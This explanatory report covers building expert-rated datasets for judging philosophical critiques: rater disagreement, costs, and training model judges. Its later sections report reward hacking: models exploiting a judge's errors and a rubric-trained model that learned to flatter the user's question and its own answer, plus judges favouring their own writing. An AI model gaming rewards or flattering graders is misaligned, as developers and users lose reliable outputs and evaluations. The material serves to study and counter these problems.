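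Some questions about a philosophical argument have a right answer, such as whether premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument makes a moral claim. But two careful people may react differently to the footbridge case even after hearing every argument. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses "subjectivity" only for questions with more than one valid answer, and warns that people also disagree because they misunderstand the guidelines or stop paying attention.

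*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues for perspectivism about arguments. Its survey covers 103 datasets, of which only 24 include the individual annotators' labels. For 45 datasets, the creators gave no information about who the annotators were. The creators of three datasets removed annotators who disagreed with their colleagues, which the survey criticises for treating diversity as an error. If a minority view later becomes common, a dataset that contains only the majority's answer will be out of date.

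The survey included a pilot study of how much the choice of annotators matters. It used 304 arguments from online debates that experts, student novices and crowd workers had all rated. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality.

| Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 |
| Novices | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 |
| Experts and novices together | 0.13 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.18 |
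| All three groups together | 0.12 |

The researchers then estimated how far off a model would be if it learned one group's average scores perfectly and was tested on another group's. On a three-point scale, its average error would be 0.69 between experts and novices and 0.43 between experts and crowd workers. The crowd workers' averages followed roughly the same trend as the experts', while the novices' averages bore almost no relation to the experts'. A developer who used students as cheap substitutes for experts might therefore have got worse results than one who used crowd workers.

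But the pilot doesn't show that each group had a valid perspective of its own. Only three experts rated each argument, so part of the gap is probably noise that would also appear between two sets of experts. The paper acknowledges that it didn't separate mistakes from legitimate differences. It treats the experts' modest agreement as a clear sign of subjectivity because they developed the rating categories themselves, but they may still have found those categories vague.

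The opposing view is that some judgements are better than others, and that a model should learn the better ones. If a philosopher overlooked a false step, their rating shouldn't count towards the model's predicted distribution. The number of people who hold a view is also a poor guide to its quality. A model can correctly predict that 80 per cent of raters will accept a bad critique without learning that the critique is bad. Majority voting doesn't solve this problem, because the people who understand an argument best may be outnumbered.

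Developers also have a practical reason to want a single score, because reinforcement learning uses one number as the reward for each response. If experts score a critique 0.1 and 0.9, developers have to decide what reward to give it. The choice depends on the model's purpose. A developer who wants objections that can persuade readers from both camps might use the lower score, while one who wants a wide range of ideas to investigate might use the higher.

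For philosophy, it is probably best to correct mistakes first, then keep the disagreements that remain, along with each rater's reasons. Developers can always average the individual scores later, but if they store only the average, the individual scores are lost. Xu and Jurgens note, however, that perspectivist methods, which preserve such disagreements, need richer annotation and more computing power, and that somebody still has to choose whose perspectives to include.

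### One researcher's judgement

LMCA largely avoids the problem of combining scores because Cooper rated almost everything. This also makes the ratings more consistent. If a different philosopher had rated each position, one critique might have scored higher than another only because its rater was more generous.

The disadvantage is that Cooper's outlook becomes part of the answer key. Dhoot and colleagues used LMCA to check whether their training had damaged models' conceptual reasoning. They compared the models with a single reference rater on up to 747 critiques, using the same distance measure as the 52-critique exercise. If Cooper were the reference, a model that matched Kastner's scores exactly on the critique about the two people without legs would have an error of 0.31 on it. That is about twice the usual distance between Cooper and a colleague, even though the model would be agreeing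 with another expert.

This matters less when researchers compare a model before and after training, as Dhoot and colleagues did. Arbuzov points out that a bias can't change a ranking if it raises every model's score by the same amount. A bias that favours particular models still can, for example if one model shares Cooper's intuitions about freedom. A model trained on Cooper's ratings may also acquire those intuitions and apply them to arguments Cooper has never seen.

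To address the worry about relying on a single rater, Cooper's team had the other five raters score critiques too. Their first public announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, explains that this was done to validate Cooper's ratings. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues described agreement between raters as high compared with agreement between humans and models. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the 52-critique exercise, so Cooper's initial scores should reflect ordinary work. The other raters usually did know, and may have taken more care than normal.

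Cross-rating can expose a bias that only Cooper has, but it is much less likely to expose one the whole group shares, because most of the people checking the ratings were Cooper's colleagues. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

The published LMCA scores are averages of the experts' ratings, but averaging reduces Cooper's influence only on critiques that someone else has also rated. More than half of the critiques have a single rating, which is nearly always Cooper's, and when there are two, Cooper's usually counts for half the average. Philosophers from other traditions could rate a random sample without seeing the existing scores. If their scores differed from the team's in a consistent direction, the two groups could discuss why and find out whether either had made a mistake.

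## What an expert rating costs

If three philosophers from other traditions each rated the same random sample of 200 LMCA critiques, they would produce 600 ratings. At 15 minutes per rating, the work would take 150 hours and cost $15,000 at $100 an hour. The full cost would be higher because the philosophers would first have to learn the rubric, someone would have to check their work, and if a firm recruited them, it would charge a fee.

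A developer can estimate the whole cost, C, with a short formula:

C = (w/s) × [nt/(1 − f) + H]

- n is the number of usable ratings, which is the number of items times the ratings per item
- t is the time per rating, in hours
- f is the share of ratings that the developer pays for but rejects
- H is the hours of other work, such as writing items, training raters, reviewing and discussion
- w is the hourly pay
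- s is the share of the developer's money that reaches the workers, which is 1 if the developer hires them directly

### A budget for a dataset of LMCA's size

LMCA had 2,140 ratings in August 2026. At 15 minutes each, they would take 535 hours, or $53,500 at $100 an hour. At 30 minutes each, both figures double. Most of the raters were on the Redwood team, so these numbers are an illustration and not the project's real budget.

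The other costs depend on how the developer runs the project. Suppose experts write 500 of the critiques, at 45 minutes each, and the rest come from models and existing texts at no cost. Six raters each train for 20 hours and spend eight hours discussing a sample. A reviewer spends six minutes on each accepted rating, and the developer rejects and replaces one rating in ten. Everyone earns $100 an hour, which is 65 per cent of what the developer pays a supplier for their time.

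| | 15 minutes per rating | 30 minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|
| Usable ratings | 535 hours | 1,070 hours |
| Rejected ratings | 59 hours | 119 hours |
| Writing critiques | 375 hours | 375 hours |
| Review | 214 hours | 214 hours |
| Training | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Group discussion | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Total | 1,351 hours | 1,946 hours |
| Pay | $135,100 | $194,600 |
| Price including the supplier's share | about $208,000 | about $299,000 |
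| Price per usable rating | about $97 | about $140 |

In the cheaper version, the usable ratings account for $53,500, about a quarter of the price, and the supplier keeps roughly $73,000. Doubling the time per rating raises the price by only 44 per cent, because most of the other work stays the same.

Training is a small part of the total here only because six people do all the rating. If the developer spread the same work over 60 people, training would take 1,200 hours, more than twice the time spent on usable ratings. A few raters who stay for months are therefore much cheaper than many who leave after a week, although each rater in a small group also has more influence over the answer key.

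Group discussion looks cheap because it covered only 52 critiques. Those critiques received 274 ratings, which would take 68.5 hours at 15 minutes each. Adding the 48 hours of meetings brings the total to about 2.2 hours of expert time per critique, or $224. A developer with money left over could have experts rate and discuss every critique this way, but there are cheaper ways to improve the ratings.

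| Improvement to all 1,461 critiques | Extra hours | Extra pay at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One rater looks at every critique again | 365 | $36,500 |
| Four people rate every critique | about 930 | about $93,000 |
| Every critique gets the full treatment of the 52 | about 2,740 | about $274,000 |

The first option is probably the best value, because Cooper's solo recheck of the sample seems to have removed much of the early disagreement. Rechecking won't correct a lasting bias, so it makes sense to spend some of the savings on outside raters.

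### Cheap raters and cheap ratings

A low hourly rate doesn't guarantee a low cost per usable rating. If checking a rating costs v, each usable rating costs:

(wt + v)/(1 − f)

Suppose Anna charges $150 an hour, takes 15 minutes per critique and produces usable work 95 per cent of the time. Ben charges $60, takes 25 minutes and produces usable work 60 per cent of the time. Checking each rating costs $10. Anna's usable ratings cost ($37.50 + $10)/0.95 = $50 each, while Ben's cost ($25 + $10)/0.60 = $58. The gap is wider if some of Ben's bad ratings get past the reviewer.

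Even two ratings that both pass review may not be equally informative. Turned around, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters, k, that a developer needs for an average with reliability ρ_k:

k = ρ_k(1 − ρ₁)/[ρ₁(1 − ρ_k)]

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* reports a pilot study in which Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 among experts and 0.14 among crowd workers. If these figures roughly match the reliability of a single rating, an average with a reliability of 0.75 would need about four experts or 18 crowd workers. If each rating takes 15 minutes, experts paid $100 an hour would cost about $95 per argument. Crowd workers paid $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, would cost about $69.

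So on reliability alone, the crowd is better value, but the 18 crowd workers would only give a stable estimate of what crowd workers think. A developer pays experts for validity, and it is hard to tell how much of it the extra money buys because nobody has an answer key for philosophy.

### What firms advertise

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the hourly rates advertised for this kind of work. On 4 December 2026 the board listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

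| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of these gaps exist because platforms hire in different countries. Even among roles open to US residents, though, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in the typical kind of work. Roles with the same title may differ greatly in seniority, since a "medicine" role could suit either a surgeon or a nursing student.

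The fields in the board's main findings do not include philosophy or any other humanities subject. The closest category may be red-teaming and AI safety, where people try to provoke a model into behaving badly. Its median for US residents was $90, and platforms ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. Mathematics and science also had a median of $90, though Invisible, which has advertised for philosophers, offered only $37.

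Philosophers will probably earn less than doctors or lawyers for equally difficult work, because a surgeon who rates answers gives up well-paid medical work, while a philosophy graduate may be giving up part-time teaching. The $100 an hour in the worked budget could therefore be generous. At $37 an hour, the cheaper version would cost about $77,000 including the supplier's share, if the quality of the work stayed the same.

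Raters can also earn less per hour than the advertised rate. A rater who spends four unpaid hours on interviews and tests, then gets 16 hours of work at $100 an hour before the project ends, has earned $80 an hour. Working past a time limit without recording the extra time, as the television writer Chris did, lowers hourly earnings further. The median advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work each role provides.

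Suppliers' figures are closer to what people receive than advertised rates are. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's experts averaged $85 an hour in October 2025, and some specialists earned up to $200. At Labelbox, another supplier, about 20 per cent of contractors earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10 per cent more than $120, according to company figures cited by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Rates of $150 or more therefore seem unusual, though adverts feature them prominently.

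### What suppliers keep and laboratories spend

*Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts contractors' pay at 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue, the total its customers pay. At that rate, a customer would pay $121 to $142 for an hour that earns the contractor $85. The rest covers recruitment, checking, administration and profit, so a developer who hires philosophers directly will save only part of it.

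Contrary Research gives an earlier figure for Mercor's markup of about 35 per cent, from February 2024. If Mercor added 35 per cent to contractors' pay, the customer's price for $85 of work would be about $115, and contractors would get 74 per cent of it. But Contrary Research compares the figure with other firms' gross margins, which are a share of the customer's price. If the 35 per cent is also a margin, contractors got 65 per cent, which is in the middle of Sacra's range.

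Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. If Sacra's range applies, contractors received between $368 million and $430 million. Because Mercor depends on a few customers, it can lose a lot of work at once. Meta, for example, paused all its projects with Mercor while investigating a security breach.

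Many headlines about these firms use annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it took in over the year. Sacra estimates Mercor's annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026, but The Information's figures imply that the company took in only about $360 million during 2025. The same caution applies to Handshake's revenue. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

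Total spending by laboratories is harder to establish, and Dzieza and Field (2025) warn in *Feeding the machine* that no good statistics exist. They report rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion that year, and $8 billion in 2030, on experts and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. If five companies accounted for most of the $10 billion, they averaged nearly $2 billion each, so either OpenAI planned to spend unusually little or the two estimates cover different kinds of data.

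At the worked example's cost of $208,000, OpenAI's reported budget for 2025 could have paid for about 4,800 projects like LMCA, though there may not be enough good philosophers to staff them. Lack of money is unlikely to stop a leading laboratory from commissioning one, but for a university department, $208,000 may be the whole of a research grant.

### Whether people cost more than computing

Researchers have made two well-known arguments that human work is, or should be, the most expensive part of building a language model. The arguments concern different kinds of work.

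Models first learn language from books, articles, code and web pages, and most of the writers received nothing from AI developers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write this text for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour. At those rates, a trillion words would take about 556 million hours and cost $2.1 billion. The estimated cost of each model's text was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model.

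The wage and writing speed are both cautious choices. Few people could write an academic paper at 30 words a minute, since most of the work is thinking and research. Applied to LMCA, the method would put the cost of a rating's seven numbers at about a cent and a half, because it would count only the typing, not the 15 minutes of reading and thought.

The larger problem is that replacing something can cost far more than anyone would pay for it. Developers use trillions of words partly because most of them are free. If they had to pay for each one, they would drop duplicates and low-quality pages and train on much less. At the lower end of Kandpal and Raffel's range, using a tenth as much text would bring its cost down to that of training.

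Developers could also share the cost. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists nonrivalry among data's distinctive properties, meaning that one developer can use a text without leaving less of it for others. If all 64 models had used the same text, with the cost split equally across them, the range of 10 to 1,000 would fall to roughly 0.2 to 16. This overstates the saving because the models used different collections, though many of the collections overlapped.

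Kandpal and Raffel's main claim is about what developers owe writers, and a writer might deserve payment even if the developer could have managed without the text. Their estimate is much weaker as evidence of what developers would pay in a market for text.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that contamination can make data rival, as when one developer trains on a test set and spoils it for everyone else. If a developer pays $208,000 for expert ratings, they cost about $4,200 per model when used to test 50 models, but about $42,000 per model if they leak after five. This gives LMCA's creators a financial reason to restrict access.

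The other argument is based on what developers already pay. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The suppliers' revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

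But the two totals cover different things. A supplier's annual revenue includes data for failed experiments, unreleased models and customers who built none of the models on the list. The computing total leaves out failed experiments, the research before each final run and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang state these exclusions in footnotes, but a reader who sees only the title could easily think that laboratories spend more on people than on computing.

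The result reverses when both figures cover a full year. Contrary Research puts 2024 revenue from all customers at more than $1.2 billion for Surge and about $870 million for Scale, or roughly $2.1 billion together. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on computing for training that year. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing for research and development at $4.1 billion. ForkLog's article mentions rumours that Anthropic might spend about a quarter of that in a year on simulated applications for training.

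Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the increase in labelling costs largely to Mercor's growth and don't expect it to continue. The factor of 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one very small company could dominate. It is very unlikely to be the growth in the suppliers' combined revenue. If the 2024 total was at least $2.1 billion, the 2023 total would have been about $24 million, which is implausibly low given that investors had already valued Scale at $7.3 billion in 2021.

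Zhu and Kang present two case studies of individual models. Training SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, took $360 of computing, and they estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000. Training MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and roughly 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. However, MiniMax did not say what it paid, and the $100 applies only if people labelled the examples. Using existing problems with known answers, or having another model write the solutions, would have cost much less.

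The largest laboratories' latest plans allocate far more money to computing than to data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. It reportedly expects to spend $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030, only a quarter of its planned training budget for 2026. Anthropic plans to spend as much as $567 billion on computing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Spending on data could still catch up. The commentator willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, predicts that it will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that free text is running out and laboratories will have to buy or commission more of what they need. Five companies with OpenAI's reported 2030 budget would spend $40 billion in total, so the forecast requires much faster growth than OpenAI seems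 to expect.

Zhu and Kang's conclusion is much more likely to hold for a small philosophy project. The researchers who fine-tuned Qwen used about 340 expert-rated critiques. At $97 per usable rating, one rating for each critique would cost about $33,000. A training run on so few texts would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars, so a team could repeat the training many times for the price of a few dozen new ratings.

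## Using models to extend a small set of expert ratings

A language model can rate a critique for a tiny fraction of the $97 or so that a usable expert rating cost in the worked budget. If its ratings are good enough, a developer can buy a few hundred expert ratings and have the model supply the next hundred thousand. The usual way to build such a model judge is:

1. Experts rate a few hundred items.
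2. The developer sets some of them aside for testing. It's safest to set aside whole positions with all their critiques, so that the judge can't learn a position's weak point from one critique and use it to score another.
3. The developer gives a model the rubric and either shows it some rated examples or trains it on the ratings.
4. The developer compares the model's scores with the experts' scores on the items set aside.
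5. If they are close enough, the judge scores new work, such as another model's answers on a test or its outputs during training.

The fourth step shows how well the judge does only on work like the items the experts rated. New work may be different, especially if a model wrote it to get a high score from the judge.

### Training Qwen on LMCA

Models that rate LMCA critiques normally write out their reasoning, and developers average several attempts because the scores vary. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge designed to use less compute and to learn from numerical ratings alone. The judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, receives the rubric and is asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning first.

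A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a digit). The researchers averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If Qwen assigns 20 per cent to 3, 50 per cent to 4 and 30 per cent to 5, the score is 4.1. The same text would get the same score every time, so one run is enough.

Training only this average to match the expert's score would have caused a problem. Qwen could have matched a middling score by putting half the probability on 0 and half on 9, which would mean that the critique is either worthless or perfect. The researchers therefore gave Qwen a target probability for every digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's score. If m is that score on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target for digit d is:

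p_d = e^(−(d − m)²/2σ²)/Z

Z is the number that makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. With m = 4 and σ = 1, for example, the target is 40 per cent for 4, 24 per cent each for 3 and 5, and about 5 per cent each for 2 and 6. The penalty is the same as for soft labels, −Σ p log q, where q is Qwen's probability for each digit. If Qwen's probabilities form a curve of the same width but centred on the wrong digit, an error of three digits adds roughly nine times as much to the penalty as an error of one. Penalising small errors lightly suits expert ratings because they are imprecise.

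The researchers kept Qwen's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate model on each training set for three passes through the data. On all five test sets, the trained model ranked critiques better than the original Qwen. On average, it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and had three attempts at each critique.

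Three epochs were too few. The researchers trained another model for twelve epochs on one of the five splits. They used 262 critiques for training instead of 343 because they held some out to monitor progress. The table gives the weighted pairwise ranking error on the test set, where lower is better.

| | English critiques | Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
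| Three epochs, 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs, 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Training for twelve epochs on less data cut the English error by 52 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for three epochs. In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 with written reasoning, but this test used different critiques, so the result can't be compared directly with Qwen's. If this split was typical and the three-epoch model closed half the gap to Opus on it, Opus's error would be roughly 0.041, and the twelve-epoch model would have closed about four-fifths of the gap.

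It's surprising that 262 ratings made so much difference, because they are too few to teach a model to judge arguments about ethics, voting and decision theory. Qwen must already have been able to tell many good critiques from bad ones, and the ratings taught it to use that ability when asked for a score. The researchers draw the same conclusion, which is good news for anyone with a small budget. But a few hundred ratings are unlikely to teach a model a distinction it doesn't already understand.

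### What Qwen learned

Most of the improvement came from critiques the expert considered nearly worthless. One test set had 100 critiques with an expert score of 0.1 or less.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original Qwen's average score | Original Qwen gave 0.9 or more | Trained Qwen gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

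The original Qwen scored all the critiques far too high. Even the human-written ones averaged 0.62, and the extra inflation for model-written ones was small by comparison. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left the order unchanged, so for the ranking to improve, Qwen must have lowered some scores more than others.

It could have done this by following the arguments more carefully, or by learning that critiques that sound machine-written usually get low scores. In LMCA, the second method would often work. The rewording test described earlier rules out only dependence on particular phrases.

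The original Qwen's scores also barely changed when the critiques' wording did, so it probably overrated model-written critiques because of something other than their phrasing, such as the kind of objection that models tend to make or the way the team chose the critiques. The trained model could be using the same features.

The researchers also tested the models on Mandarin translations, where the three-epoch models did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. They suspect that they stopped training too early, and the twelve-epoch model's result supports this. But they tried the longer training on a split where three epochs had already improved the Mandarin results, so it is unclear whether it would have helped on the two splits where the models did worse.

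A more demanding test would have the trained Qwen rank human-written and model-written critiques of a position separately, so that guessing whether a human or a model wrote a critique would not help it.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Qwen gave its scores without any written reasoning. In the 2025 draft on LMCA, Cooper and colleagues found little benefit from the "thinking" modes that companies had trained for mathematics and code, although a person who scored a critique immediately after reading it would probably miss the difference between the two Aunt Dahlia critiques. They compared ten pairs, each made up of either one model with thinking on and off or two sister models with and without it. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, far smaller than the margins of error.

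The 2026 researchers ran a small test before training Qwen:

| | Score only | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

In the 2026 test, reasoning reduced Qwen's error by 8 per cent and Opus's by 23 per cent. The 2025 test, which appeared to find the opposite, measured something different. In that test, models without a thinking mode still wrote an analysis before giving their scores. For example, the response that called the bad Aunt Dahlia critique "devastating" went through the whole rubric one criterion at a time. Cooper and colleagues were testing whether a thinking mode adds anything to ordinary written reasoning, whereas the 2026 test removed written reasoning altogether.

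Both results could easily be true of the same model. A strong model may benefit from writing out an analysis but gain little from writing a longer one in the style of a mathematics solution. It is still unknown whether the 2025 finding holds for the latest models. The LMCA leaderboard can't be used to test this because, as Epoch AI notes, every model on it runs at maximum reasoning effort.

The effect of reasoning varies on other judging tasks. Apollo Research (2026) found that reasoning helped small judges but not the strongest ones when they looked for failures in AI coding sessions, the opposite of the pattern in the table above. When asked to reason step by step in *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests about arguments, Qwen3-32b ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 5,845 of 7,720 argument-quality items (76 per cent). The paper also describes a tendency to pick the middle label,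 apparently because it is the safe choice.

The content of a judge's reasoning probably matters more than its length. Cooper and colleagues found that giving models rated examples could make them reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of their worst mistakes. Training can have a similar effect. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training judges to copy example judgements often falls short on tasks that require complex reasoning. They instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict and lets it find its own reasoning. This could suit LMCA, which has plenty of scores but few written explanations. It might also show whether Qwen improved mostly at rejecting junk because that requires the least reasoning.

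### Scoring critiques that no expert has read

Researchers can also use rated examples to test how well a model writes critiques. Cooper and colleagues describe the method for a position with three expert-rated critiques. One model writes a fourth critique, and a second model rates it after receiving the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their ratings. This is called few-shot judging because the judge learns from a few examples in its prompt and needs no training.

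The examples show the judge how strict the experts are and can also reveal the flaw in an argument. A judge that sees the experts' scores for the two Aunt Dahlia critiques has a good chance of working out why one fails. It could then recognise a third critique that repeats the mistake in different words. The examples help less with new objections, which are the kind a developer would most like to find.

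Cooper and colleagues call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate" but give no error figure. Their index so far covers only how well models judge critiques, though they hope to add how well models write them. The method needs positions with several rated critiques, but 163 of the 442 positions in the 2025 draft had only one.

A developer can check a judge on new critiques by having experts rate a random sample of them, then use the experts' ratings to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge gives 10,000 new critiques an average score of 0.50. Experts rate 100 of them and score them 0.12 lower than the judge did, on average. The corrected average for all 10,000 is 0.38.

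The correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, needs fewer expert ratings than using experts alone. How many fewer depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. Once the judge's scores have been rescaled to fit the experts' as well as possible, the share of the variance that they leave unexplained is 1 − r². With a very large number of judged critiques, each expert rating is therefore worth:

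1/(1 − r²) ratings

If r is 0.75, 100 expert ratings are as informative about the average as 229 would be without the judge. At LMCA's estimated ceiling of 0.85, they are as informative as 360. The judge therefore reduces the number of expert ratings needed, but a few hundred ratings would still be far less informative than a hundred thousand.

The saving may be even smaller when the judge is no better than the model it is judging, which is roughly the case when a developer uses its best model to judge that same model. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2024 that, in this situation, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if answers are either right or wrong.

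### Rewarding a model for meeting a rubric

A judge's scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Asking for one overall score is the simplest option, but many developers give the judge a list of criteria for each task. If criterion i has weight w_i, and c_i is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

R = Σ w_i c_i/Σ w_i

A response that meets criteria weighted 3 and 1 but misses one weighted 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible in fields where no program can check the final answer.

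Shashwat Goel and colleagues tested the method on research plans in 2025. A research plan has no answer key, because several good plans may exist and carrying out even one could take months. The team used a model to extract research goals and a rubric for each from published papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans, using an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. The judge was no more capable than the model in training, but it had the rubric, which contained information from the original paper.

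Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70 per cent of the research goals; about 50 per cent would have meant no improvement. They also approved 84 per cent of the rubric items. The team also trained models on medical papers and other new papers and reported relative gains of 12 to 22 per cent, but other language models, not experts, judged those results.

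The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve work that only experts can assess. Philosophy may be harder, because a rubric drawn from a philosophy paper would reflect what one philosopher found convincing, and a model could earn full marks by repeating the paper's arguments. A machine-learning paper reports a method and whether it worked, so a rubric drawn from it is based partly on test results. The researchers who trained Qwen on LMCA think the natural next step is to use their judge as a reward, but they have not yet reported trying it.

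### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

Those researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Even if a judge makes only random errors, its scores become less trustworthy when a developer selects the work it scores highest. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques of a position and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half their variance is error. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the highest score will average about 0.80. On average, half of that critique's lead over the mean score comes from error, so its true quality will average about 0.55.

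That is still a good result, because 0.55 is well above 0.3. Training is more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit errors in the judge that would rarely appear in 100 ordinary critiques. If the judge overrates a certain phrase, the model will learn to use it everywhere.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. Since they could not ask people to rate every output, they used a large reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. At first both scores rose. After a while the large model's score began to fall, even as the small model's kept rising. When the language model simply picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed a curve of the form:

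score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, beyond which the responses get worse. Larger reward models and more training data generally delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models learned almost nothing, so a judge trained on 340 ratings may also learn too little. But Qwen 3.6-27B is much more capable than the models in that study, so the threshold may no longer apply.

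Rubrics can be exploited too. In 2025, Zenan Huang and colleagues at Ant Group trained a model with rubric rewards, and it began to open its answers by praising the user's question and close them by praising its own response. They studied the high-scoring answers from early runs, wrote a further rubric that penalised such tricks and trained again. Training then ran for longer before reward hacking returned. However, someone has to notice a trick before they can write a rule against it. In philosophy, the trick might be a deep-sounding objection that would fool most readers as well as the grader.

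Another remedy is to use several judges and reward the model only when all of them approve. In a simulated setting like Gao's, Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this nearly eliminated the problem when the model picked the best of many responses. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes, as philosophers from one school can.

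A developer can also stop training early, or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Both keep the model's responses closer to the kind the judge was tested on, but the model improves less. Collecting new expert ratings as the model changes is a longer-lasting solution. Judges trained on one generation of models' responses often do worse on the next generation's, so a set of ratings gradually becomes less useful even if nobody is trying to fool the judge.

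### Preferring text that sounds like a model

Model judges often favour their own writing. In a 2024 study of news summaries by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both distinguished their own summaries from others more often than chance, and tended to rate their own more highly than human readers did. Training the models to recognise their own writing better strengthened this preference.

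Using a judge from a different company removes the simplest form of this bias. It may not remove a general preference for fluent, well-organised prose, because models from different companies learn from similar text and often write alike. Rewording everything before judging it helps too, but only with surface style.

Training on expert ratings worked better in the Qwen experiment, where the trained model gave none of the 58 weak model-written critiques a high score. But model-written critiques in LMCA are often weak, and long critiques by Cooper and colleagues are usually strong, so a judge could learn to give low scores to anything that sounds like a model and high scores to anything long that sounds like a Redwood researcher. That judge would underrate models' best objections as models improve. If a developer used it as a reward, it might teach a model to copy the researchers' style.

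The remedy is to include more exceptions in the dataset, such as strong critiques by models and long, polished, bad ones by people. These are harder to collect than ordinary critiques because someone has to write a bad argument whose flaws take effort to find, and an expert still has to rate it.

### When models write, choose and score

Work on LMCA uses models at nearly every stage. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 draft. The team chose critiques for which the best model judges gave different ratings, and added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not those ratings were deserved. Cooper also used model judges to help decide which ratings to recheck, and the team then used the dataset to score models.

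This process is only partly circular, because a person chose the final critiques and rated them without seeing a model's opinion. But the selection made critiques that confused the judges of 2025 more common in LMCA than they would be in a random sample, so those judges look worse than they are. A later model with different weaknesses has an advantage over them even if its reasoning is no better.

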